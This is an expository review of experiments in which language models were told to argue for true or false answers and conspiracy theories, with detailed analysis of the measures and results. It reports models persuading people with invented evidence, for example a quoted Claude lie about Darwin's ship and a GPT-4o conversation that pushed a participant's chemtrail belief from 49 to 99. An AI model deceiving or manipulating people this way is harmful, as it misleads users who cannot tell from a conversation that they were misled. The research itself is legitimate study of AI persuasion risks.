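# Experiments comparing truthful and deceptive persuasion by language models

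## What the experiments test and how they measure it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's minds in conversation. In these experiments, researchers instruct a model to argue for either a correct answer (truthful persuasion) or an incorrect one (deceptive persuasion), and measure how much people's views change in each case.

The comparison bears on whether someone who changes their mind after a long conversation with a chatbot has ended up with a better view. The change is evidence for the new view only if such conversations move people toward true conclusions more readily than toward false ones. If the model could have talked the same person into the opposite conclusion just as easily, the change reflects which side the model took and is no evidence of which side is right.

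That matters for AI-assisted reflection, which means talking with an AI system to reconsider a belief, judgment or preference before settling on it. The system may argue for a view, supply facts and objections, or only ask questions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), for instance, participants read a primer on a policy and then spend seven minutes with a model prompted to act as a neutral, "neo-Socratic" partner. The model helps them state their views and separate what they know from what they assume. They then discuss the policy in groups of three. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) had earlier proposed "AI reflectors", taking encouragement from a study in which a model talked people out of conspiracy theories. It also warned that models may spread false beliefs during reflection, and that people may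 rely too much on the models.

### A study that argued in one direction

That encouragement comes from the best-known study in the field, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The participants were 2,190 Americans who believed some conspiracy theory. Each described the theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people whose rating was at least 50.

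In the first of two main experiments, a random 60 percent of participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which tried to refute the specific evidence they had offered. The other 40 percent talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. In both experiments, belief among people who discussed their theory with the model fell by about 20 percent from its initial level. When the researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, the belief had not risen again.

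Costello, Pennycook and Rand concluded that people who believe conspiracy theories can revise their views when the counterevidence is good enough and addresses their own reasons for believing. Many psychologists had thought that these beliefs serve emotional needs and so resist evidence. The model's evidence seems to have been sound. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

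People heard mostly accurate information and ended up with more accurate beliefs, but the design cannot show whether the accuracy caused the change. Participants may have weighed the evidence and found it strong. They may instead have given way to an articulate partner that had a detailed reply to everything, in which case they would have given way as readily if it had defended the theory. Both explanations predict the same fall in belief when the model argues against the theory, and the experiment did not test what happens when it argues for it.

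The data include a little of the missing comparison. In 1.2 percent of cases, the participant named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control research programme, and the conversation produced no detectable fall in belief. There were so few of these cases that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The model may also have confirmed that the conspiracy was real, even though it was asked to refute it.

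Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, later reported that the effect persists when people believe the AI is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found reductions for theories about health. But success in reducing conspiracy beliefs doesn't show how well the same technique would promote them. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand said that whether the technique works equally well for true and false content was a key open question.

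### The two-direction design

The remedy is to have the persuader argue both ways and let chance decide which. In outline:

1. The researchers record what the participant believes, either as a choice between two answers with a confidence rating or as a rating of how likely a statement is to be true.
2. A random draw assigns the persuader a side. The participant does not see the draw.
3. The participant and the persuader exchange messages, usually for a few minutes.
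4. The participant answers the original question again.
5. The researchers calculate how far each participant moved toward the persuader's side, and compare the average for true conclusions with the average for false ones.

Random assignment is the most important part of these designs. If researchers compared committed believers whom a model talked out of a conspiracy theory with committed sceptics whom it talked into one, any difference might come from the people, since believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* by recruiting people who are unsure about a theory and randomly assigning them, at even odds, to a model that argues against it ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans,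 and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) randomly assign truthful or deceptive persuasion separately for each quiz question, so the same person can encounter both within ten questions.

The experiments also differ in what they count as true. Researchers can check the answers to quiz questions. Conspiracy theories are a less exact stand-in for false claims, since some turn out to be correct, and Costello and colleagues treat them as a proxy for claims with little credibility.

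The result of interest is the truth advantage, which is how much more a persuader moves people when arguing for a true conclusion than for a false one. If the average shift toward the persuader's side is *T* for true conclusions and *F* for false ones, the truth advantage is *T* − *F*. A negative value means that the shift was larger for false conclusions. Persuasive symmetry is the absence of a detectable truth advantage on a stated measure. The definition includes "detectable" because a small experiment can miss a real difference, and "on a stated measure" because the same conversations can look symmetric on one measure but not on another.

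### Three ways to count a change of mind

To illustrate the counting, suppose that Ana is asked whether Rome or New York lies farther north. The correct answer is Rome, by about one degree of latitude. Ana chooses New York, with a confidence of 40 on a scale from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certainty). After talking with a model assigned to argue for Rome, she chooses Rome, with a confidence of 60.

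The simplest measure is the compliance rate, which Liu and colleagues report as the share of questions on which a person gives the answer the persuader argued for. The rate is easy to misread because it includes people who would have given that answer anyway. Suppose 60 percent of people choose the correct answer, Rome, over New York when nobody advises them. A persuader with no influence would then score 60 percent when arguing for Rome and 40 percent when arguing for New York. That 20-point gap could be mistaken for an advantage of truthful persuasion, although it comes only from prior knowledge.

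Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by basing their main tests on disagreement trials, in which the adviser argues against the person's initial answer. The person can then end up agreeing only by switching answers. However, some people would switch without any persuasion because they were partly guessing. The researchers therefore compare the switching rate with a chance baseline of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's initial confidence expressed as a fraction. The baseline ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone with no idea. Ana's *c* is 0.4, so her baseline is 30 percent.

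Change in confidence is a finer measure. Jones and colleagues place both ratings on a scale from −100 (certain of the answer the persuader opposes) to +100 (certain of the persuader's answer), and halve the difference so that the largest possible change is 100 points. Ana goes from −40 to +60, a change of 50 points. If she had kept New York as her answer but lowered her confidence from 40 to 10, she would have moved 15 points toward Rome, and a count of switches would have missed it. Participants don't choose between two answers when the topic is a conspiracy theory, so the researchers use the change in a single 0-to-100 rating and count it as positive when it moves toward the persuader's position.

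Neither switching nor confidence measures whether people end up better informed, since a participant who moves toward a falsehood counts as a success for the persuader. To measure that, Liu and colleagues compare accuracy with that of a solo control group, who answer the same questions with no persuader. In the earlier example, 60 percent choose Rome unaided. If 75 percent choose it after a model argues for Rome, and 50 percent after a model argues for New York, then truthful persuasion has added 15 points of accuracy and deceptive persuasion has removed 10. The truth advantage is the difference, 5 points. The compliance rates for the same conversations would be 75 and 50 percent, a gap of 25 points, of which 20 were already present without persuasion.

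Even with a solo control, deceptive persuasion can have more room to show an effect than truthful persuasion. When 60 percent of people already know the answer, a truthful persuader can raise accuracy by at most 40 percentage points, while a deceptive one can lower it by as many as 60. Costello and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing only people whose initial belief lay between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale, which leaves room to move both ways. Their results therefore describe only undecided people, and those with firm convictions may respond differently, in either direction.

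### Three predictions

Before reporting any data, Costello and colleagues set out three ways the comparison could go, each with a plausible argument behind it.

Truthful persuasion might work better than deceptive persuasion. Jones and colleagues registered this truth advantage as one of their hypotheses before analysing their data. People may be less gullible than is commonly supposed and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. A true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it, so a model defending it can make a stronger case. Participants might also notice when a model invents a source or leaves out relevant facts.

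The two sides might instead be equally persuasive. An argument can be compelling without being well supported, and a model can use specific details, direct replies to each doubt and an orderly chain of reasons to argue for either side. If these techniques are what persuade people, it makes little difference whether the conclusion is correct.

Falsehood might instead be more persuasive, because a persuader who can ignore the facts can make whatever claims would be most convincing, without being limited to the evidence that exists. Costello, Pennycook and Rand raised this possibility in 2024, noting that hallucinations or lies might make for more compelling arguments. This prediction applies only if the model is free to make things up, so the wording of its instructions matters. Jones and colleagues, for example, explicitly authorised their model to produce false information.

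Scott Alexander's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, is a well-known informal statement of the hope that argument favours the truth. Alexander was replying to two writers who thought that facts had failed to persuade the public and who recommended storytelling and emotional appeals instead. He objected that these methods work for any side. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. He called such methods symmetric weapons, along with rhetoric and violence, and argued that people who rely on them can at best "win by coincidence", for example by having the better film-maker. He called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, meaning one that works better for the side that is right. *Asymmetric Weapons*, a reference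 page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, credits the essay with introducing the term.

In these terms, conversation with a language model would be an asymmetric weapon if truth had an advantage, and a symmetric one, like the documentary, if truth and falsehood persuaded equally well. The prediction that falsehood wins matches a warning from the writer Davis Kingsley, recorded in GreaterWrong's *asymmetric weapons* (a version of the same reference page), that some methods favour the bad side.

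Alexander's claim was narrower than the slogan, however. He meant debate in which two people choose to talk, stick to the subject, have no audience to impress, and each accept that the other might convince them. He granted that the ideal version may never occur. The experiments meet some of these conditions, since the conversation is private, goes both ways and concerns a single question. By design, they don't meet the last one, because the model is instructed to defend a conclusion set before the conversation begins. A finding of symmetry would therefore count against the more common assumption that hearing detailed arguments and being able to answer back protects a person from being misled, but not against Alexander's claim about debate at its best.

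## Persuading people toward right and wrong quiz answers

Liu and colleagues ran the main quiz experiment that tested persuasion toward both right and wrong answers. They first posted the paper in May 2025 as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, and later retitled it and added a second experiment with another model.

### How the quiz worked

In February 2025, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people in the United States through an online platform. Of these, 354 served as persuaders, and the other 888 took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic.

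The researchers drew each person's questions from three pools of 18:

- Trivia questions were statements to mark true or false, such as whether the *Beagle* was the ship on which Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage.
- Illusion questions set a real answer against an invented one. For the first person on the moon, the choice was between Neil Armstrong and "Lassie Armstrong".
- Forecasting questions concerned events two weeks away, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would close higher than it stood on the day of the quiz.

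For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for a right or wrong answer. Human persuaders and Claude both saw the correct answer to the trivia and illusion questions. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". They had two to three minutes for each question, and the researchers asked both the quiz taker and the persuader to write at least two messages.

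Everyone received £5. The researchers paid a further £10 to the 50 most successful human persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a persuader, and the 25 most accurate who worked alone. The bonuses gave quiz takers a reason to resist bad advice and human persuaders a reason to try hard, which matters because a model can look impressive when its human competitors make little effort.

The researchers told Claude it was playing a role in a game its partner had consented to. They asked it to write short, casual messages and to claim, if anyone asked, that it was guiding the person to the right answer. They also told it that lying was allowed. Claude lied to one quiz taker while arguing that the statement about the *Beagle* was false. It said that Darwin had sailed on HMS *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* had been Captain Cook's ship, which swaps the two ships, and that it remembered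 this from a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task said that the ship was called the *Terrier*, after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

### How often people followed the persuader

When Claude argued for the right answer, people gave it 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 percent for human persuaders. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people gave it 45.7 percent of the time, compared with 35.4 percent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 points in truthful persuasion and 10.3 points in deceptive persuasion.

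When Liu and colleagues excluded twelve questions that more than 90 percent of people working alone had answered correctly, Claude's lead in deceptive persuasion stayed close to ten points, but its lead in truthful persuasion shrank to 2.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The human persuaders were ordinary members of the public. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems also beat people with expertise in persuasion.

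Claude's two compliance rates differ by 43 points, but most of that gap reflects what people already knew. People working alone chose the right answer 70.2 percent of the time, which would produce a gap of about 40 points even if the persuader had no influence. The gap for human persuaders was wider, at 50 points, even though they moved people equally far toward right and wrong answers.

### How far accuracy moved

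Accuracy was 70.2 percent in the solo control group. Truthful persuasion by Claude raised it to 82.4 percent, and deceptive persuasion lowered it to 55.1 percent. Human persuaders raised it to 78.0 percent when truthful and lowered it to 62.4 percent when deceptive, a change of 7.8 points each way.

Claude thus raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued against it. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the sizes of these two changes (*p* = 0.154), in an analysis they had not preregistered. A rough calculation from their group sizes and standard deviations gives a margin of error of six or seven points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from an advantage of about four points for truthful persuasion to a disadvantage of about nine.

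Because Claude argued for the right answer on about half of the questions and for a wrong answer on the rest, people who talked with it got roughly 69 percent of their answers right overall, slightly less than people working alone. Yet their average confidence was 78.9 on a 100-point scale, against 66.5 for people working alone. People with human persuaders were also more confident than people working alone but no more accurate, with an average confidence of 75.3 and about 70 percent of answers right.

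People in the control group, who worked alone, could move on after 20 seconds, while everyone else had to wait at least two minutes. The extra time may have raised confidence by itself. If it also helped people reach the right answer, then the control group's 70.2 percent is too low a baseline, and the comparison overstates the benefit of truthful persuasion and understates the damage from deceptive persuasion. Compliance with Claude also declined over the ten questions, so the averages probably understate its influence on someone using it for the first time.

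### Why compliance and accuracy disagree

Claude's truthful compliance rate was 88.6 percent, but accuracy under truthful persuasion was 82.4 percent. These figures should match in a quiz with two options, because following a truthful persuader means choosing the correct answer.

The difference comes from the forecasting questions. Nobody knew the answers when the quiz took place, so the researchers gave persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks and scored compliance as if the trend were the correct answer. They scored accuracy once the events had happened. The trend held for 14 of the 18 questions. On the other four, a person who sided with the trend after truthful persuasion counted as compliant but wrong.

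This rule explains most of the six-point gap. It would account for about four points if compliance was the same on every forecasting question, and uneven compliance could account for the rest. The definition of truthful was also somewhat loose, because the researchers told Claude to treat the outcome it thought most likely as correct, which was not necessarily the one the trend suggested.

The trivia and illusion questions are therefore a better test of arguing for and against the truth. On those questions, Claude's compliance rate was 94.0 percent when it argued for the right answer and 40.0 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Compared with people working alone, its arguments for right answers raised accuracy by about 14 points, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 19.

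### The same result on three scales

Three reasonable ways of measuring the size of a change give three different answers about whether Claude was better at arguing for the truth. The calculations below are arithmetic on the group averages that Liu and colleagues report, not tests of individual responses.

Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points under truthful persuasion and fell by 15.1 under deceptive persuasion, so deception had a slightly larger effect on this scale. Percentage points are the simplest scale and the natural one for measuring how much good or harm a persuader does, because they reflect right answers gained and lost.

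Percentage points ignore the unequal room for change, however. Here a truthful persuader had 29.8 points to gain and a deceptive persuader had 70.2 to take away. As shares of the available room, the changes are:

- truthful: 12.2 / 29.8 = 41 percent
- deceptive: 15.1 / 70.2 = 22 percent

On this scale, truth has a large advantage.

Log-odds, the scale statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes, fall between these two. If *p* is the probability of a right answer, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. People working alone had odds of about 2.36 to 1 of being right. Claude's truthful persuasion roughly doubled the odds, to 4.68 to 1, and its deceptive persuasion roughly halved them, to 1.23 to 1. The changes in log-odds are +0.69 and −0.65, which are nearly equal in size.

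By Bayes' rule, evidence of a given strength multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting odds, so it shifts the log-odds by the same amount. If a conversation worked like evidence, equally strong persuasion toward right and wrong answers would shift the log-odds by equal amounts.

The share-of-room scale is the most favourable to truth, but it assumes that everyone who would have answered correctly can be misled. Some of those people guessed, while others know the answer and may be very hard to move. If, as a simplification, people either know an answer or guess at random between the two options, an accuracy of 70.2 percent means that about 40 percent know and 60 percent guess, half of them correctly. If persuasion works only on the guessers, a truthful persuader can convert the 29.8 percent who guessed wrongly, and a deceptive persuader the 29.8 percent who guessed correctly.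 Both then have equal room, and Claude used 41 percent of it when arguing for the truth and 51 percent when arguing against it, so the truth advantage becomes a disadvantage. Real people have varying degrees of confidence in their answers, which affects how easily they change their minds, so the true figure for available room lies somewhere between these extremes.

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of scale. On the trivia and illusion questions, which people working alone seem to have answered correctly about 80 percent of the time, truthful persuasion changed the log-odds of a correct answer by about +1.4 and deceptive persuasion by about −1.0. Truthful persuasion therefore had the larger effect in log-odds, although deceptive persuasion's effect was larger by about five percentage points when measured in accuracy. When Liu and colleagues instead excluded the twelve easiest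 questions, the changes in accuracy were +15.3 and −10.9 points, so truthful persuasion had the larger effect even in percentage points. The near-symmetry of the full quiz therefore partly reflects its mix of easy, hard and unanswerable questions. Deceptive persuasion still lowered accuracy by more than ten points under each of these selections, so nothing in the analysis suggests that people were well protected against it.

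### A second model and more familiar topics

Few people are attached to a particular answer about Darwin's ship. In a follow-up experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the trivia and illusion questions but replaced the forecasting questions with topics closer to everyday life and controversy. Six questions were about personal finance, such as whether gold had outperformed shares over the past century. Twelve were about alleged conspiracies, half of them real. The real ones included tobacco companies burying evidence that smoking is deadly, and the false ones included a film studio staging the moon landings.

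The persuader was DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers assigned 374 people to talk with it and 185 to work alone. Accuracy was 75.3 percent among people working alone. Truthful persuasion raised it by 8.3 points, to 83.6 percent, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5 points, to 57.8 percent.

The table compares all three persuaders on the three scales. Each cell lists the figure for truthful persuasion first and deceptive persuasion second. The share of room uses the simple version, which counts everyone.

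| Persuader | Percentage points | Share of available room | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 / −15.1 | 41% / 22% | +0.69 / −0.65 |
| Human persuaders | +7.8 / −7.8 | 26% / 11% | +0.41 / −0.35 |
| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 / −17.5 | 34% / 23% | +0.51 / −0.80 |

DeepSeek did better at arguing for wrong answers on two of the three scales. If people's scores varied about as much as in the main experiment, chance would not easily produce the difference of nine percentage points. The model and the questions both changed, so it is hard to tell which was the cause. The higher starting accuracy also left less room for truthful persuasion to raise it.

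The follow-up is weaker as a comparison between models and people because it had no human persuaders of its own. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the humans from the main experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other. The comparison is more reasonable on the trivia and illusion questions, which both experiments used. On these questions, truthful compliance was 94.0 percent for Claude, 91.9 percent for DeepSeek and 89.8 percent for the human persuaders. Deceptive compliance was 40.0, 34.7 and 28.2 percent, respectively. Differences between the groups of participants could have contributed to DeepSeek's middle position. The comparison of DeepSeek's truthful and deceptive persuasion doesn't have this weakness, because it uses random assignment and a control group from the same experiment.

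### Certainty as a possible explanation

Liu and colleagues analysed the wording of the messages to find out why the models beat people. Claude's messages averaged 29 words, compared with 13 for the human persuaders, and had longer sentences and harder words. Human persuaders used hedges, such as "maybe", "probably" and "I guess", about 40 percent more often than the models. The models used far more maximizers, words of extreme certainty such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally".

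A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups could arise through a third factor, was consistent with maximizers explaining part of the models' advantage. Liu and colleagues suggest that people trust speakers more when they sound sure. If so, this would help explain why the advantage appeared for both right and wrong answers, since a persuader can sound equally sure of either. They add that the style may backfire when a model insists on something the quiz taker knows is false.

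The evidence that certainty made the messages more persuasive is limited, because nobody varied it independently. The more emphatic messages were also longer and more detailed, so any of these features, or something the researchers did not count, could have persuaded people. The list of maximizers contains only eight words and omits "definitely", although Liu and colleagues mention that word when discussing the models' confident style and Claude used it repeatedly in the conversations they reproduce. A direct test would have the same model argue for the same answers with and without emphatic wording.

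Beliefs about whether the partner was an AI seem a less likely explanation. About half of the people who talked with a human thought they were talking with an AI, and they did not differ significantly in compliance or accuracy from those who guessed correctly. But the groups were small, and Liu and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

### An earlier test in which the models were poor liars

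Google had already run a smaller experiment with essentially the same design. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak, Sessa and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on a family of Google models, describes "Web of Lies", one of a set of tests that Google DeepMind researchers had developed to look for dangerous capabilities. Participants had short conversations with a model about simple factual questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. The model argued for the correct answer in half the conversations and the incorrect answer in the other half. The researchers asked participants for their answer and their confidence before and after each conversation, so they could measure change directly instead of relying on a solo control.

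The results, from 100 participants, differed considerably from those of Liu and colleagues. Gemma 2 27B, the largest model in the family, moved beliefs 18 percent toward correct answers when it argued for them, but did not move them toward incorrect ones when it argued for those. Three of Google's Gemini models moved people 20 to 22 percent toward correct answers and only 1 to 9 percent toward incorrect ones. Human persuaders moved people 20 percent toward correct answers and 23 percent toward incorrect ones, though the margins of error were wide, at 13 and 14 points.

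The human persuaders in Web of Lies misled people about as effectively as they informed them, as did those in the later quiz. If the models had been worse at misleading people because people are good at recognising false claims, the human persuaders should have been worse at it too. The models' truth advantage in Web of Lies therefore probably came from a weakness in how they argued for false answers. They may have lied less readily or less plausibly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with explicit permission to lie as part of a game, showed no such weakness in 2025. The two experiments used different models, instructions and questions, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results. But the results do show that a truth advantage found with one model may not hold for another.

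## Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

Quiz takers usually have little reason to care which of two answers is right. Conspiracy theories are closer to the beliefs someone might want to think over with an AI system, because people can half believe them for years and connect them with their other beliefs.

In January 2026, Costello and colleagues posted three experiments that tested whether a model could raise belief in conspiracy theories as easily as lower it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the July version, added a fourth experiment and slightly changed some of the earlier figures. Both versions are preprints. Studies 1 and 2 compared raising belief ("bunking") with lowering it ("debunking") when the model was free to lie.

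### How the conversations worked

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, described it briefly, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only participants whose rating was between 25 and 75, so that every rating could rise or fall by at least 25 points. In Study 1 the average starting rating was 55, so it could fall by 55 points or rise by 45.

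The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which argued either for the theory or against it. In both conditions, they told the model to be as persuasive as possible and keep to its assigned side, and allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard version.

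Costello and colleagues reproduce one bunking conversation from Study 2, which is far from typical but shows how much some people's beliefs changed in a few minutes. The participant was unsure whether the government controls people's behaviour with "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft, and initially rated their belief at 49. GPT-4o endorsed the theory and made up evidence for it. The participant began to write about standing up to people in power, and their rating rose to 99. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims and explained that the trails are ordinary condensation, and the rating fell to 10.

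### The average changes

In Study 1, which had 1,092 participants, bunking raised belief by 13.6 points on average and debunking lowered it by 12.1. If debunking counts as truthful persuasion, the truth advantage was −1.5 points. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .23); a gap at least this large would often occur by chance even if the model were equally persuasive in both directions. The January version reported a rise of 13.7 points and *p* = .22.

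In Study 2, which had 814 participants, bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. The truth advantage of 1.0 point was again not significant (*p* = .47). The standard safeguards did little to stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories. An automated evaluator judged that the model tried to promote them in 97 percent of bunking conversations, the same share as in Study 1.

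In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, the choice of scale changed which side seemed to have the advantage. The choice matters less here because people started near the middle. In Study 1, bunking moved the average rating about 30 percent of the way to the top of the scale, and debunking moved it about 22 percent of the way to the bottom. In log-odds, the changes were about +0.58 and −0.49. Bunking had a slightly larger effect on all three scales, but the gaps are small and these figures are calculated from group averages.

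Two effects may differ even when the measured difference between them is not significant, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are more informative. The interval runs from a 4.0-point advantage for bunking to a 1.0-point advantage for debunking in Study 1, and from 1.7 points for bunking to 3.6 for debunking in Study 2. A rough average of the two studies, weighted by their precision, gives bunking an advantage of 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The data are therefore consistent with a small advantage for debunking, but not with one that is large compared with the average shifts of 12 to 14 points.

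Costello and colleagues made their claim more cautious between versions. In January, they wrote that the model without safeguards was as effective at increasing belief as at decreasing it. In July, they wrote that they had found no consistent evidence of a truth advantage. The later wording fits the data better, especially after the fourth experiment.

### Results with newer models

Study 4 had 1,272 participants and used four models released after GPT-4o. The researchers kept each model's standard safeguards but again allowed it to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it. The other three mostly followed their instructions. The table compares them with the two versions of GPT-4o.

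| Model | Rise from bunking | Fall from debunking | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

Costello and colleagues describe the differences between bunking and debunking as fairly small. That is true of Grok, but less so of Claude, which was better at promoting the theories, and Gemini, which was better at refuting them. A rough calculation from the reported confidence intervals suggests that if a model were equally persuasive both ways, a gap as large as either of these would arise by chance only 2–3% of the time. With three models compared, one such gap could still be due to chance.

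The new results therefore suggest that any advantage in raising or lowering belief depends on the model, and that models are not reliably better at arguing for the truth. The three newer models also changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o did, but this may not be due only to the models, because the researchers recruited these participants separately and changed parts of the procedure.

### What the equal averages hide

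The same average change can come from a large effect on a few people or a smaller effect on everyone. If a model moves two people out of ten by 60 points and has no effect on the other eight, the average change is 12 points, the same as if it moved all ten by 12 points.

In Study 1, belief shifted at least 40 points in the direction the model argued for in 16 percent of debunking conversations and 7 percent of bunking conversations (8 percent in the January version). Small shifts were more common with bunking. Costello and colleagues suggest that bunking persuaded many people that their theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to largely give theirs up. They found the same pattern in the later experiments.

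The large changes produced by debunking are the best evidence in these studies that truth has some advantage in changing beliefs. A person whose belief rises from 55 to 65 is still undecided, but one whose belief falls from 55 to 10 has rejected the theory. If large changes matter more in practice, debunking had the more important effect, even though the average changes were about the same size.

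But part of the gap may come from the starting ratings. A person can fall by 40 points only if they start at 40 or above, and can rise by 40 only if they start at 60 or below. The average start was 55, and the reported effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about nine in ten people had room for a 40-point fall, but only about two in three had room for a 40-point rise. That would make large shifts about 1.4 times as common with debunking, but they were more than twice as common. Unequal room therefore probably explains some of the difference but not all. The researchers also examined the distribution only after seeing the data, although the pattern appeared again in Study 4, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

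People also differed in how easily the models could change their beliefs. Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and used a machine-learning method to look for traits that predicted larger changes. For each person, they estimated the difference between their belief after bunking and their belief after debunking. The difference was 17.5 points in the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39.1 in the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions. Frequent users of AI were harder to move, as were people with more education, though only slightly. Politics, religion, race and age made no reliable difference.

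The distance also varied by theory. It was 38.7 points for the claim that the 11 September attacks were an "inside job" and 18.3 points for an alleged cover-up at Area 51, an American military base that features in many stories about aliens.

### People preferred the model that misled them

After the conversation, participants in Study 1 rated the model. The people who had talked with the bunking model gave it higher marks in three respects:

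- **Strength of its arguments:** 4.11 for bunking and 3.84 for debunking, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- **New information:** 6.15 and 5.14, on a scale from 1 to 10.
- **Collaboration:** 0.83 and 0.41, on a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative).

Participants rated the two models as about equally unbiased. Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking. The standard model in Study 2 received similar ratings, but the difference in trust was not statistically significant in that study (*p* = .078).

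Costello and colleagues suggest that the bunking model seemed more collaborative because it affirmed a belief that participants already half held. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so arguing against those theories challenged their judgment. The researchers also suggest that arguments for a conspiracy theory may feel more informative because they are more surprising.

The first explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, the preference for the bunking model should be strongest among people who started at 70 and should shrink or reverse among those who started at 30, who leaned against their theory. If the second is right, there should be no such reversal, so comparing the two groups' ratings would help to distinguish the explanations.

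One result in the July version seems to contradict the others. Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, leaving out conversations in which the model did not follow its instructions, and report that overall ratings of the AI were 0.23 standard deviations higher after debunking. Their abstract and discussion still say that participants liked the bunking model more. Study 4 would have to show a very strong preference for debunking to reverse the combined average, so the sentence reporting this result may have the direction reversed.

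The ratings in Studies 1 and 2 suggest that people can't rely on their impression of a conversation to tell whether a model has misled them. Participants found the bunking model's arguments somewhat stronger than the debunking model's and no more biased, even though the bunking model was allowed to make up evidence.

### The corrective conversation

The researchers did not want participants to leave believing claims that a model had invented. After participants in the bunking group gave their second rating, the researchers told them that the AI had misled them and started a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims. The correcting model could see the whole first conversation, including the misleading model's instructions. Participants then rated their belief a third time.

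The correction reversed the bunking effect, at least for a few minutes. In Study 1, it cut belief by 19.2 points (17.7 in the January version), which left belief 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started.

In Study 1, debunking alone lowered belief by 12.1 points from its starting level, about twice as much as bunking followed by a correction. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so the comparison is fair, and it suggests that hearing the case for the theory first may still have had some influence after the correction.

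It is also hard to tell which part of the correction worked, because participants learned that the AI had deceived them and heard a detailed rebuttal within the same few minutes. Learning of the deception may have been enough to make them discount everything they had heard. It also made it fairly obvious which way the researchers expected the next rating to go. Outside an experiment, nobody would normally reveal at the end of a conversation that the model had been lying, or have a record of every claim that needed correcting.

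The new experiments don't show whether the effect of an immediate correction lasts. A month later, a participant might remember a striking piece of invented evidence and forget that it was false. In the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, the effect of debunking lasted at least two months, but those participants had not first heard a model argue for their theory. The new experiments also don't show how long the effects of bunking would last without a correction, because testing this would mean leaving people misinformed.

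Study 4 also corrected the debunking conversations. The models had permission to lie in those too, and some of their claims against the theory were false. The correction reversed the effect of bunking, but the effect of debunking remained. This is a kind of truth advantage, since belief in the true conclusion survived the removal of false claims, but it depends on someone pointing out which claims were false.

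### Could something else explain the results?

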